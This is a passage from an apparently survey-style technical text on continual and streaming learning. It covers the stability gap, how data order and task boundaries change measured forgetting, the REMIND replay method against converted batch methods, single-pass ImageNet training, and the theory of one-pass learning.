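An average over the stream can still hide brief failures. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, looked for them by testing after every update. Their main learner used replay, mixing equal numbers of new and stored examples in each mini-batch. The learner trained on one task after another, and every test measured its accuracy on up to 1,000 held-out examples from each task so far.

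Whenever a new task began, accuracy on the earlier ones dropped steeply and then partly recovered. De Lange and colleagues named this the *stability gap*. To measure it, they took the lowest accuracy that each earlier task reached at any time after the learner had finished it, and averaged these minimums. They call the result *min-ACC*. It depends heavily on how often one tests:

| Test after every | Split-MNIST | Split-MiniImagenet | Mini-DomainNet |
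|---|---|---|---|
| Update | 73.0% | 0.5% | 9.6% |
| 10 updates | 77.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% |
| 100 updates | 91.3% | 3.1% | 15.8% |
| 1,000 updates | 91.3% | 3.6% | 16.5% |

Split-MNIST presents the ten handwritten digits in pairs, and Split-MiniImagenet presents 100 classes of photographs five at a time. Mini-DomainNet keeps the same classes but changes the style, for example from clip art to paintings. The learner's final accuracy on Split-MiniImagenet was 32.9%, but its accuracy on earlier tasks had fallen to an average low of 0.5% during training.

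Tests at task boundaries miss the drop because the learner recovers before the next test. On Split-MNIST, accuracy could fall by 18 points within ten updates, but a task lasted about 500 updates, which left plenty of time to relearn. Even tests every 100 updates can miss it. On a CIFAR10 stream tested that often, the tests in two of five runs did not show that accuracy on the fourth task had fallen to zero.

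The minimum of thousands of noisy measurements will be somewhat too low, but this effect is far too small to explain the difference between 73% and 91%. On Split-MNIST, cutting the test sets from 1,000 examples to 100 lowered min-ACC from 73.0% to 69.4%, while testing on all available examples gave 72.3%.

De Lange and colleagues trained these learners for ten passes over each task, except on Mini-DomainNet, where they fixed the number of updates instead. They repeated two of the experiments with a single pass, and the gap remained. On Split-MNIST, accuracy fell by nearly 40 points within ten updates, but the usual measure, which compares accuracy at task boundaries, showed only 5% forgetting. On CIFAR10, the learner finished with 41.8% accuracy, but its accuracy on every earlier task had dropped to zero at least once.

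### Why the drop happens

De Lange and colleagues split each update into a part that comes from the new examples and a part that comes from the old ones:

$$\nabla L = \alpha \nabla L_{new} + (1-\alpha)\nabla L_{old}$$

Each gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction and strength with which a set of examples would change the weights, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the old and new gradients. When a task ends, the network already fits the stored examples well, so $\nabla L_{old}$ is close to zero, while the new examples produce large errors and so a large $\nabla L_{new}$. The first few updates therefore follow the new examples almost exclusively, and the error on the old examples rises until $\nabla L_{old}$ is large enough to counteract the change. On this account, replay works partly by letting the network relearn what it has just lost.

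The same reasoning applies to elastic weight consolidation. Its penalty grows with the distance between the current weights and those at the end of the previous task, so it gives no protection at the first update, when that distance is zero. As expected, De Lange and colleagues found a gap with this method too. The reasoning fits gradient episodic memory less well. This method corrects any update that would increase the error on stored examples, which should help, but its gap was larger than that of plain replay, and De Lange and colleagues only partly explain why.

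The drop became smaller but persisted even when the buffer held every example. It was larger when the tasks differed more. In a test with rotated digits, increasing the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees reduced final accuracy by 6.6 points and min-ACC by 25.1.

Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) found the same pattern in agents that learn by trial and error to balance a pole on a cart (*The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*). Each agent learned three versions of the problem, which differed only in how the four numbers describing the cart and pole were scrambled. It kept practising all earlier versions in equal proportion, so it never lacked old data. With all four algorithms tested, performance on an earlier version fell sharply after at least one switch to a new version.

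Pusch and colleagues also compared the weights before and after each switch. For two of the algorithms, moving in a straight line from the old weights to the new ones would have kept performance on the first version near its earlier level, on average, but the agents took a worse path during training. At least for those two algorithms, the drop was therefore not necessary for learning the new version, and a better optimisation method might avoid it.

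Several recent papers try to find such a method. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gradually raises the weight of the new task's examples from zero, which substantially reduces the drop. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) instead adjusts how strongly the network's units respond to their inputs during learning. It also mentions that researchers have observed stability gaps in large language models.

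It is less clear how much a temporary drop matters if the learner recovers. De Lange and colleagues worry about safety-critical systems, and about attackers who could trigger a drop by suddenly changing the data. *STABLE* (2026) argues that instability after a task switch is also a major source of lasting forgetting. Its optimiser pulls the weights back more strongly just after a new task begins, which preserves more old knowledge. But the pull also limits lasting changes to the weights, so the improvement doesn't prove that the temporary drop itself causes lasting forgetting.

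In the 2023 comparison of online methods, however, more stable methods did not always learn better features. Plain replay was less stable than average, but it learned features nearly as useful as those of a network trained on shuffled data. Supervised contrastive replay was the most stable method on CIFAR100 but had clearly worse features. So stability may matter little for a system that nobody uses during training.

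### The order of the examples

All of these scores depend on the order in which the examples arrive. The 2018 results of Hayes, Kemker and colleagues included three other learners besides the small network whose accuracy collapsed on ordered data. The table gives Omega-all on iCub World 1.0:

| | Shuffled | By class | By object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online neural network | 0.881 | 0.308 | 0.255 |
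| Nearest neighbour | 0.836 | 0.894 | 0.863 |
| Biased ARTMAP | 0.787 | 0.898 | 0.800 |
| GeppNet | 0.832 | 0.757 | 0.694 |

The online network was the best of the four learners on shuffled data but by far the worst on both ordered streams, so a researcher who tested only on shuffled data would have picked the wrong learner for a robot.

The nearest-neighbour learner stores every example and gives a new image the label of the most similar one. Adding an example never changes the others, so after the last image the store is the same whatever the order. The differences between 0.836 and 0.894 must therefore come from earlier tests, when the store held different examples. However, the store grows with the stream and so breaks the memory limit. All four learners also used features that another network had learned from over a million photographs, which made the problem much easier.

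Later streaming studies have reused the four data orders of Hayes, Cahill and Kanan: *iid* (shuffled), *class iid* (sorted by class), *instance* (object by object) and *class instance* (object by object within each class). The iid order tests whether the learner can learn from seeing each example only once. In the two class orders, a class never returns, so a learner that forgets it has no chance to relearn it. In the instance order, another object of the same class may appear later, and Hayes and her co-workers consider this the most realistic order for a robot.

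The order of examples also affects which replay buffer works best. Hayes, Cahill and Kanan compared a simple queue, which discards the oldest stored image of a class to make room for a new one, with their own method, ExStream, which merges the two most similar stored items. Averaged over eight buffer sizes, the queue scored 0.960 on shuffled iCub images and ExStream scored 0.953. In class instance order, the queue fell to 0.733, while ExStream scored 0.969. In that order, a small queue fills up with near-identical frames of the last object in each class, whereas on a shuffled stream the latest images are a random sample.

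Their network without a buffer scored 0.616 on the shuffled images, while the online network in the other 2018 paper scored 0.881, although both papers used the same dataset and the same kind of features. Differences in set-up between laboratories, or even between two papers from one laboratory, can evidently be as large as differences between methods.

Few datasets allow all four orders, because the two instance orders require a record of which images show the same object and in what sequence. Ordinary photograph collections have no such record, so *Class Incremental Online Streaming Learning* could use the instance orders only on iCub World and tested its larger datasets with the other two.

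Each of the four allows many orders, because the experimenter still has to choose which class or object comes first. Ten classes alone can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways. Hayes, Kemker and colleagues recommend running several permutations and reporting the mean and standard deviation, so that the result does not depend on one lucky arrangement.

Several permutations may still be too few. Five random orders have a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) of including none from the worst tenth, and it takes 29 orders to bring that chance below 5%. *The Lie of the Average* (2025) argues that a few random class orders can give a misleading mean and severely understate the variance. It proposes using the similarity between tasks to construct an easy, a medium and a hard order instead. *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (2026) tried 50 random task sequences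 in each of its domains and found that final performance depended strongly on the sequence. Both papers study task-by-task training, but a single-pass learner cannot revisit earlier examples to make up for a bad start, so there is little reason to expect it to be less sensitive to order.

### Where one task ends and the next begins

A natural stream has a fixed order, but a researcher who wants to measure forgetting must still decide where to divide it. In *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of this choice using 40 weeks of traffic from a Czech internet provider. Their model forecast one feature of the traffic at 100 addresses, ten minutes ahead. They cut the stream into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days and kept the data, model and training budget the same. Each length is two days more than a whole number of weeks, so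 the weekdays line up the same way.

They compared four methods: replay, elastic weight consolidation, learning without forgetting (which penalises changes in the network's outputs), and plain fine-tuning (which has no protection against forgetting). Forgetting here is the rise in error on earlier tasks by the end of the stream, from the lowest error since the model learned them. A negative value means the error fell further. All figures are multiplied by 1,000.

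| | Error, 9 days | Error, 30 days | Error, 44 days | Forgetting, 9 days | Forgetting, 30 days | Forgetting, 44 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 5.71 |
| Replay | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 | 0.20 | −0.01 | 2.15 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.27 |
| Learning without forgetting | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.54 |

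With 44-day tasks, errors are two and a half to three times as high as with 30-day tasks, and fine-tuning causes a good deal of forgetting. From the 30-day results alone, forgetting would look negligible and the choice of method almost unimportant. Elastic weight consolidation has the highest error of the four methods with 9-day tasks and the lowest with 44-day tasks.

The large differences between columns should be read with some caution. Filat and colleagues divide the values to be forecast by the largest value in each task's training data, so moving a boundary also changes the scale of the errors. Each way of cutting the stream also produces different test examples. Comparing methods within one column avoids both problems, so the reversal for elastic weight consolidation is more informative than the differences between columns, though its lead at 44 days is tiny.

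Filat and colleagues suggest checking a division before any training by shifting its boundaries by up to a day and measuring how much the differences between tasks change. The 9-day division is the most fragile by this check. They also use a related measure of how much two divisions differ. The 30-day and 44-day divisions are the most alike by that measure, but their errors are very far apart, so it is not yet a reliable guide to which divisions will give similar results.

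The models in this study trained for many epochs on each task, so the task boundaries affected both what they learned and how the researchers scored them. A streaming learner that receives no signal at task boundaries will learn the same thing wherever the researcher places them. Its forgetting score can still change, because that score compares accuracy at two moments that the researcher chooses.

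## Why is batch training a poor model of learning in real time?

Researchers who prefer streaming tests raise four objections to incremental batch training. The learner has to wait for each batch to fill, it can't use anything new until training on the batch ends, the repeated passes take a lot of computation, and the learner can tell from the boundaries between batches when the data change. These objections probably matter more for a household robot than for an online shop that retrains its recommendation model every night.

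### The robot and the shop

Incremental batches can be very large. Researchers usually divide ImageNet, a dataset of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, into ten batches of 100 classes, so each batch has 100,000 photographs or more. If one photograph arrives per second, 100,000 of them take nearly 28 hours, and the average photograph waits about 14 hours before training starts. *Class Incremental Online Streaming Learning* argues that an autonomous agent cannot wait like this, because it often has to learn from new examples immediately and without interrupting its service. The shop doesn't have this problem, because it collects sales all day anyway and its batch is complete when it wants to train.

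A robot's designer could shorten the wait by choosing smaller batches. A thousand photographs take 17 minutes to arrive, and 51 take less than a minute. The wait is therefore a good objection to batch training only if methods built for large batches work badly with small ones, which experiments can test.

Training adds to the wait. BiC, a leading batch method from 2019, needed nearly 65 hours to learn ImageNet, or about six and a half hours per batch if the time divides evenly. A network can make predictions halfway through its training, but they may be poor, as Rainbow Memory's were. The shop can keep using yesterday's model until the new one is ready, but this causes a delay of up to a day, so a product that goes on sale in the morning doesn't benefit from that day's purchases until the next day. Such a delay would be a problem for news, though it hardly matters for furniture.

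Repeated passes also take a lot of computing time, which is a serious problem on a robot's battery-powered processor but a minor one in a data centre at night. Wolfe and Kyrillidis (2022) add in *Cold Start Streaming Learning for Deep Networks* that systems such as shop recommenders often run on cloud servers, where memory is less of a concern too. A shop with enough storage could avoid forgetting altogether by retraining offline on all its past sales every night.

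The objection about boundaries is the hardest to assess, because batches can supply several kinds of information. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning* distinguishes task labels, which identify the task an example belongs to, from task boundaries, which only mark when the data change. Labels raise scores greatly if the model also gets them during the test. In one experiment in *REMIND Your Neural Network to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, five methods learned the ten classes of CORe50 two at a time. They scored between 0.893 and 0.925 on Omega-all with task labels at test time, and between 0.410 and 0.417 without them. Much of this difference arises because a label makes the question easier by reducing the choice from ten classes to two.

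Boundaries alone seem to help much less. In the 2023 comparison of online methods, a replay method that used boundaries finished with 30.4% accuracy on CIFAR100, and the best method without them reached 29.9%. On the other benchmark, the method without boundaries was more accurate, with 23.6% against 22.7%.

The way classes are grouped into batches can also help. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LibContinual* with five small image datasets, including handwritten digits, clothing and house numbers. In one version, each task contained the classes of a single dataset. In the other, the researchers shuffled all the classes before dividing them into tasks. The final accuracy of RanPAC, one of the best methods in the first version, fell from 87.1% to 58.0% in the second. Li and colleagues suggest that such methods exploit what the classes within a task have in common. Grouping by dataset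 did not help every method. iCaRL, a much older one, scored about 81% or 82% in both versions, and another method improved by 24 points when the classes were mixed.

The shop knows exactly when each batch ends, but its customers buy the same products before and after midnight. In the ImageNet experiments, by contrast, each batch brings 100 new classes and the old ones never return. An incremental batch test can therefore be unrealistic even for a service that trains in batches. The test's timing does suit the shop, since customers only encounter a finished model.

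Some systems would need both online and batch learning. "REMIND Your Neural Network to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting" suggests an agent that learns online during certain hours and consolidates offline in others, much as the brain replays memories during sleep. Neither a streaming test nor a batch test alone would be a good model of how that agent learns.

### How REMIND learns

REMIND is a replay method for image-recognition networks. Earlier methods stored images for replay, but REMIND stores compressed outputs from an intermediate layer of the network. The idea comes from a theory that the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, stores compressed patterns of brain activity.

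For ImageNet, REMIND uses ResNet-18, a standard design, and splits it into a lower part $G$, which contains most of the layers, and an upper part $F$, the last three. Before the stream starts, the researchers train the whole network offline on 100 randomly chosen classes and then freeze $G$ permanently. They call this step *base initialisation*.

For each photograph, $G$ produces a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 512 numbers at each. REMIND compresses these numbers through *product quantisation*. It cuts each set of 512 into 32 pieces of 16 and replaces each piece with the closest of 256 typical pieces learned from the base classes. One byte can record each choice, so a photograph takes up $7 \times 7 \times 32 = 1{,}568$ bytes, about a hundredth of its size as raw pixels.

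When a new photograph arrives, REMIND does the following:

1. It passes the photograph through $G$ and compresses the result.
2. It draws two random sets of 50 stored items from the buffer and reconstructs them.
3. It crops the reconstructions at random and blends them in pairs, which gives 50 mixed items.
4. It updates $F$ once, using the new item and the 50 mixed ones.
5. It stores the new item. If the buffer is full, it first deletes a random item from the class with the most items.

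REMIND blends items $a$ and $b$ into $\lambda Z_a + (1-\lambda) Z_b$, where $Z_a$ and $Z_b$ are their reconstructed grids, and blends their labels in the same proportion. It draws $\lambda$ from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, so most blends closely resemble one of the two originals.

The compression and the blending both help. The full method scored an Omega-all of 0.855 on ImageNet. The score fell to 0.818 without the cropping and blending, and to 0.778 when a cruder form of compression replaced product quantisation. Storing the features uncompressed raised it only to 0.868 and used nearly 16 times as much memory.

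The researchers also used REMIND to train models that answer questions about pictures. On CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes, REMIND scored 0.720 with shuffled questions and 0.979 with questions sorted by type, when the buffer could hold half the data. Sorting usually lowers scores, and the researchers think the sorted order may have acted as a curriculum here. The two runs also had different base data, since the sorted run began with a complete question type and the shuffled run with a random tenth of the dataset.

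### From batches to a stream

The researchers converted three batch methods to learn from a stream, to test whether they could cope. All three store photographs and use *distillation*, which penalises the network when its outputs drift from those of an earlier copy. iCaRL assigns an image to the class whose average features are closest to the image's own. The Unified classifier changes the output layer and the training objective so that old and new classes are treated more equally. BiC adds two parameters that correct a bias towards new classes.

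The researchers converted the methods by cutting the number of epochs to one and setting the mini-batch size to 51 to match REMIND. Every method started from the same base initialisation and received the classes in the same order. Each buffer held 1.51 GB, enough for 10,000 raw photographs or 959,665 of REMIND's compressed items.

The comparison also included two simpler streaming methods. ExStream, the replay method that merges similar stored items, trained only the last layer. Streaming linear discriminant analysis (SLDA) keeps a running average of the features for each class and one shared estimate of how features vary around those averages. It picks the class that best fits a new image and needs no replay.

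The table gives results on ImageNet. Accuracy is averaged over tests after every 100 classes, and an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses (top-5 accuracy).

| | Accuracy, batches | Accuracy, stream | Omega-all, stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiC | 82.4% | 40.6% | 0.440 |
| Unified | 76.6% | 56.8% | 0.614 |
| iCaRL | 63.6% | 28.6% | 0.306 |
| REMIND | 80.6% | 78.7% | 0.855 |
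| SLDA | – | 69.3% | 0.752 |
| ExStream | – | 52.7% | 0.569 |
| No buffer | – | 26.8% | 0.288 |

The paper reports a drop of over 19 points for the best method, which was Unified, the best of the three after conversion. BiC, which had been the best in batches, lost almost 42 points. iCaRL stored 10,000 photographs but ended up barely ahead of a network with no buffer. SLDA beat all three, although it does little more than keep averages. Seeing each image only once does not hurt its accuracy, because a running average over 1,000 images equals the average of all of them taken together.

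The three methods ranked differently on CORe50 when the classes came in sequence. iCaRL lost only four points (41.9% to 37.9%) and finished first, while Unified lost 17 and BiC 19. The CORe50 networks started from weights trained on all of ImageNet, and a classifier that relies on average features probably benefits most when those features are already good. None of the three methods could run on the shuffled or object-by-object orders without modification, because they are designed for classes that never return in a later batch.

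REMIND took less than 12 hours to learn ImageNet, compared with 65 for BiC. Much of this advantage must come from its frozen layers, which process each photograph only once, so that replay involves just the last three layers. REMIND didn't save time by practising less on each photograph. It trained on 51 items for each of about 1.15 million new photographs, or some 59 million items in total, while an ordinary offline model that trains for 90 epochs processes 115 million.

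### Why the converted methods did badly

The simplest explanation for online learners' low accuracy is that they train too little. In the 2023 comparison, plain replay scored 28.2% on CIFAR100, and shuffling the stream raised that only to 35.3%. Wolfe and Kyrillidis trained an offline model on the same dataset for 200 epochs and got 78.6%. The order of the classes therefore accounts for about seven points of the gap. Short training is the most obvious cause of the other 43, although the online learners also used a slimmer network.

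The REMIND paper doesn't specify how many of the 51 images in a mini-batch were new, so it is unclear how severe the shortage was for the converted methods. If all 51 were new, these methods made about 23,000 updates over the stream, while REMIND made more than a million. If only one was new, they made as many updates as REMIND.

Small mini-batches can also upset *batch normalisation*, a standard component of networks like ResNet-18. During training, it rescales each internal signal $x$ using the mean $\mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_B^2$ of that signal over the current mini-batch:

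$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The mean and variance of 256 shuffled images are good estimates for the whole dataset, but those of a few images from one class mostly reflect that class. The network predicts using running averages of these values, which drift towards the most recent examples when the stream is sorted. Frozen layers can keep the values from their offline training. The REMIND experiments did not measure this effect separately, so its share of the losses is unknown.

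Distillation causes a different problem, because a stream has no obvious moment to copy the network. In incremental batch training, the learner makes a copy at the end of each batch and uses it as a fixed reference for the next. In a stream, a copy made after every image is almost identical to the current network and offers little protection, while a copy that is never replaced hasn't been trained on recent classes. The converted methods also store the old network's outputs for a whole batch before they start learning from it, which takes a lot of extra memory. A later method, DER++, avoids the problem by saving the network's outputs with each image when the image enters the buffer.

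The choice of which images to keep often depends on a complete batch too. iCaRL, Unified and BiC use *herding*, which selects images whose average features are close to the average for the whole class. That average is unknown until the last image of the class has arrived. On a stream, herding is fairly easy to replace with *reservoir sampling*. This method stores the $n$-th example with probability $m/n$, where $m$ is the buffer size, and deletes a random stored example to make room. Every example seen so far then has the same chance of being in the buffer. *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (2022) used reservoir sampling for all the methods it compared, including a version of iCaRL that recalculates its class averages from the buffer.

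Finally, the network sees far more examples of each new class than of each old one. When the last 100 ImageNet classes arrive, a buffer of 10,000 photographs holds about 11 for each of the 900 old classes, while each new class has nearly 1,300. A network trained on this mixture learns to favour the new classes. BiC's two extra parameters are meant to correct this bias, but they help only if the network has learned its classes reasonably well, and one pass may not be enough for that. REMIND largely avoids the imbalance because its buffer holds around a thousand items per class.

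### How fair was the comparison?

REMIND's score depends heavily on what its network learned before the stream began. Wolfe and Kyrillidis repeated the ImageNet experiment with fewer base classes. Omega-all fell from 0.856 with 100 classes to 0.848 with 50 and 0.651 with 10. Scores based on the model's single best guess fell faster, from 0.835 to 0.727 and then 0.478. They also ran REMIND on CORe50 without the initial weights from ImageNet. When classes arrived in sequence, with the images shuffled within each class, its score dropped from 0.971 to 0.628, slightly below the scores of ExStream and SLDA.

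The REMIND paper anticipates part of this criticism by testing the three converted methods with the same lower layers frozen. Omega-all scores fell by 10.6 points for iCaRL and just under 3 for the other two, so freezing is evidently no advantage in itself. But REMIND's stored features remain usable only while the layers that produced them stay the same. Without freezing, REMIND could not use its buffer of 959,665 items, three quarters of the training set.

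Wolfe and Kyrillidis showed that a streaming learner does not need offline training. Their method, Cold Start Streaming Learning, starts from random weights, trains every layer, and stores whole images. It alters the images heavily during training, for instance by pasting part of one into another. With 1.5 GB of memory it scored 0.740 on ImageNet, well below REMIND's 0.855. With 8 GB it scored 0.873 against REMIND's 0.856, and when it stored the images as JPEG files on disk it reached 0.951. Although each photograph arrived only once, the method replayed 100 stored images with every new one, so it trained on about 129 million images over the stream, more than the offline model does in 90 epochs.

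The three batch methods also ran under conditions they weren't designed for. The researchers took most of the training settings from the original papers, where the methods had many epochs to learn each batch. Such settings often include a learning rate (the size of each update) that drops after a certain number of epochs, which may never happen in a single epoch. REMIND, by contrast, had a schedule made for the stream. Its learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.001 over each class, but this schedule depends on knowing roughly how many images the class will contain, which a strict stream would not reveal.

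The 2023 comparison tuned every method for its online setting, using 200 trials per method on the first four tasks. Of the eight methods that trained throughout the stream, all but A-GEM finished within about two points of one another on CIFAR100. A-GEM uses stored images only to restrict its updates. Retuning might also have narrowed the gaps in the REMIND study. Its results show that BiC, Unified and iCaRL do not work on a stream when the methods are only minimally changed, but a careful redesign could do considerably better.

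### LibContinual's single-pass test

Li and colleagues ran a broader check with LibContinual, a software library of methods from 19 continual-learning papers. They first reproduced the published results, then reran the methods with one epoch and mini-batches of 10. The table compares the two sets of results on CIFAR100. The first three methods train a network from scratch. The other six start with a large network already trained on other data, keep it frozen, and train small additions to it. The figures are final accuracies, except those for iCaRL and Unified, which are averages over the tests after each task.

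| | Original settings | Single pass |
|---|---|---|
| BiC | 54.1% | 6.0% |
| iCaRL (average) | 63.7% | 19.7% |
| Unified (average) | 62.3% | 12.8% |
| RanPAC | 91.8% | 88.1% |
| InfLoRA | 86.5% | 83.0% |
| CodaPrompt | 85.3% | 81.7% |
| DualPrompt | 83.2% | 76.2% |
| L2P | 82.9% | 79.1% |
| MoE-Adapter | 78.9% | 79.4% |

The original settings differ in buffer size and in how they divide the classes, particularly for the first three methods, so small differences between the columns mean little. But a fall from 54% to 6% is too large for these differences in settings to explain. Li and colleagues attribute it to inadequate fitting, because the methods can't see the data repeatedly. On CIFAR10, elastic weight consolidation scored exactly 10%, the same as a model that gives one answer for every image.

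Some of the rankings changed in the single-pass test. BiC had the lowest final accuracy of the three older methods, at 6.0% compared with 6.5% for Unified and 16.2% for iCaRL, although it was clearly the best of them in REMIND's batch experiment on ImageNet. ERACE, a replay method designed for online learning, was the best method without a pretrained network, at 24.7%. Among the six pretrained methods, the top three kept their places and the bottom three finished in reverse order, though L2P and MoE-Adapter were practically tied in the single pass.

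The choice of a pretrained network mattered much more than any of these changes. The weakest of the six scored three times as high as ERACE. A frozen network with good features needs to learn little more, and one pass is nearly enough for that. The ranking of the six depends on the dataset. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, MoE-Adapter came first with 86.6% and RanPAC reached 69.7%.

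### A single pass over shuffled photographs

All these experiments combine a single pass with an awkward order, so it is hard to tell how much each hurts performance. In *One Pass ImageNet*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2021) removed the ordering problem by shuffling ImageNet and delivering it once, in mini-batches of 128. Counting only the model's top guess, their ResNet-50 reached 76.9% accuracy after the usual 90 epochs and 30.6% after a single pass without replay. Accuracy was more than 46 points lower with a single pass, even though no class was ever absent for long.

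Replay recovered most of the lost performance. For each new mini-batch, the network also trained on up to eight mini-batches from a buffer. With eight, it did as much training as in nine ordinary epochs. The buffer favoured images that were difficult for the network, but this raised the score only slightly, from 64.7% with random replay to 65.0%.

The researchers also trained networks in the ordinary way, with the whole dataset in storage, for the same total amount of training:

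| Training, in epochs | Replay, 1% stored | Replay, 10% stored | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44.7% | 45.7% | 46.1% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 57.2% | 59.0% |
| 6 | 58.9% | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| 9 | 59.3% | 65.0% | 68.2% |

With a tenth of the images in storage, the single-pass learner was 11.9 points behind the 90-epoch model but only 3.2 points behind ordinary training of the same length. The other 8.7 points were lost by training for nine epochs instead of 90, and a batch learner limited to the same amount of computation would lose them too. On sorted classes, REMIND similarly lost less than two points when it moved from batches to a stream. When a learner can store and replay enough, having the data arrive only once reduces its accuracy little.

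None of these replay learners is single-pass under Read and Žliobaitė's strict definition. *ORFit* (2022) likewise rules out training on stored data, and also requires that new updates have little effect on earlier predictions.

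## How much can be learned from a single pass in principle?

A learner on a stream can do worse than one trained offline for three reasons: it sees each example once, it can store only a little, and it may get the examples in an awkward order. Experiments with neural networks usually combine all three, but theorists can study them one at a time.

A learner that sees each example only once loses no accuracy if its memory and time are unlimited, because it can save the whole stream and train on it offline afterwards. Read and Žliobaitė similarly note that a system can turn a single-pass stream into several passes internally. A single pass therefore reduces accuracy only when memory or computation is also limited, and for some problems even a tight limit doesn't reduce it.

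### Statistics that need only one look

The simplest case is an average. If $m_{n-1}$ is the mean of the first $n-1$ values and $x_n$ is the next value, the new mean is

$$m_n = \frac{(n-1)\,m_{n-1} + x_n}{n} = m_{n-1} + \frac{x_n - m_{n-1}}{n}$$

A learner that stores only the current mean and a count can compute exactly the same mean in one pass as a batch computation would. For the values 4, 6 and 11, the running mean is 4, then 5, then 7. If the values arrive as 11, 4 and 6, it is 11, then 7.5, then 7. With several classes, the learner keeps one mean and one count per class and updates the pair that matches each label, so sorting the stream by class doesn't change the final means either.

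The learner can update covariances, which describe how features vary together, much the same way. It keeps a running total $S_n = S_{n-1} + (x_n - m_{n-1})(x_n - m_n)^\top$ and divides it by the number of examples. For the three values above, the total goes from 0 to 2 to 26, which equals $(4-7)^2 + (6-7)^2 + (11-7)^2$. Streaming linear discriminant analysis relies on such means and covariances, which helps explain why it did well on sorted ImageNet classes.

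Linear regression also needs only one pass. The weights with the smallest squared error are $\left(\sum x_i x_i^\top\right)^{-1} \sum x_i y_i$, and the learner can accumulate both sums as the examples arrive. In *Distribution-Free One-Pass Learning*, Zhao and Zhou (2017) use a recursive version that stores about $d^2$ numbers for $d$ features, however long the stream is. To cope with drift, they multiply the weight of each old example by $1-\mu$ at every step, as with the fading factor for prequential error. Their bound on the error in the estimated weights has one part that grows with $\sqrt{\mu}$, because fast forgetting leaves fewer examples to average out the noise. Another part grows with $1/\sqrt{\mu}$, because slow forgetting makes the estimate lag behind the drift. Neither part goes away as the stream gets longer. But an offline learner that weighted the examples in the same way would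 have the same error, so the error doesn't come from the single pass.

### One-pass gradient descent

For most models, no short list of sums contains everything the learner needs. Stochastic gradient descent instead adjusts the weights slightly after each example, using the update $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta g_t$, where $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss $\ell_t$ on example $t$ and $\eta$ is the step size. Its theory is most complete for *convex* problems, where any local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum. Linear and logistic regression are convex problems, but training a deep network is not.

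We can compare the learner with any fixed set of weights $w^*$, including the best one. The update changes the squared distance between the two as follows:

$$\|w_{t+1}-w^*\|^2 = \|w_t-w^*\|^2 - 2\eta\, g_t\cdot(w_t-w^*) + \eta^2\|g_t\|^2$$

Convexity implies that $\ell_t(w_t)-\ell_t(w^*) \leq g_t\cdot(w_t-w^*)$. In other words, whenever the learner does worse than $w^*$ on an example, the gradient pulls it towards $w^*$. Suppose the starting distance is at most $D$ and no gradient is longer than $G$. Adding up all $n$ steps, the intermediate distances cancel, which leaves

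$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\ell_t(w_t)-\ell_t(w^*)\right] \leq \frac{D^2}{2\eta n} + \frac{\eta G^2}{2}$$

The step size $\eta = D/(G\sqrt{n})$ minimizes the right-hand side, which then equals $DG/\sqrt{n}$. With $D = G = 1$ and 10,000 examples, the learner's average loss is at most 0.01 above that of the best fixed weights.

This holds for any sequence of examples in any order, but it concerns only past predictions. Turning it into a guarantee about new data, known as *online-to-batch conversion*, requires iid examples. The average loss along the stream then estimates the average true loss of the successive models, as in the progressive validation of Blum, Kalai and Langford. For losses between 0 and 1 on $n$ examples, the true average exceeds the observed one by more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at most $\delta$. If the observed average over 10,000 examples is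 0.12, we can be 95% confident that the true average is below 0.133.

That average is taken over 10,000 different models, but a user wants only one. In a convex problem, the loss of the averaged weights is never higher than the average of the models' losses, so the learner can keep a running mean of its weights and return it as the final model.

For convex problems in general, no method can improve on the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate by more than a constant factor, even if it stores the whole dataset. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) shows that with the step size that is best for one pass, a second pass can raise the excess loss from about $1/\sqrt{n}$ to a constant that doesn't shrink with more data. From the second pass on, the worst-case loss after $T$ steps is of the order of $1/(\eta T) + \eta\sqrt{T}$, where $\eta$ is the step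 size. The best choice of $\eta$ reduces this to $T^{-1/4}$, so a learner would still need about $n^2$ steps, or $n$ passes, to get back to $1/\sqrt{n}$. These worst cases have sharp kinks in the loss, and overfitting is slower when the loss is smooth.

The conversion fails on a sorted stream. Suppose a learner with squared-error loss and a step size of 0.01 has to predict 5,000 zeros followed by 5,000 ones. It starts at zero, takes a few hundred steps to adjust after the change, and finishes with an average loss of about 0.0025. The best constant prediction, 0.5, has an average loss of 0.25. But the learner's final prediction is 1, which would have an average loss of 0.5 on the same numbers in shuffled order.

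### The Hoeffding tree

A decision tree is harder to build in one pass, because the learner must choose the top question before collecting statistics for the ones below. Offline learners choose each question using all the data. Domingos and Hulten's streaming version, the *Hoeffding tree*, delays each choice until there are enough examples to make it with reasonable confidence.

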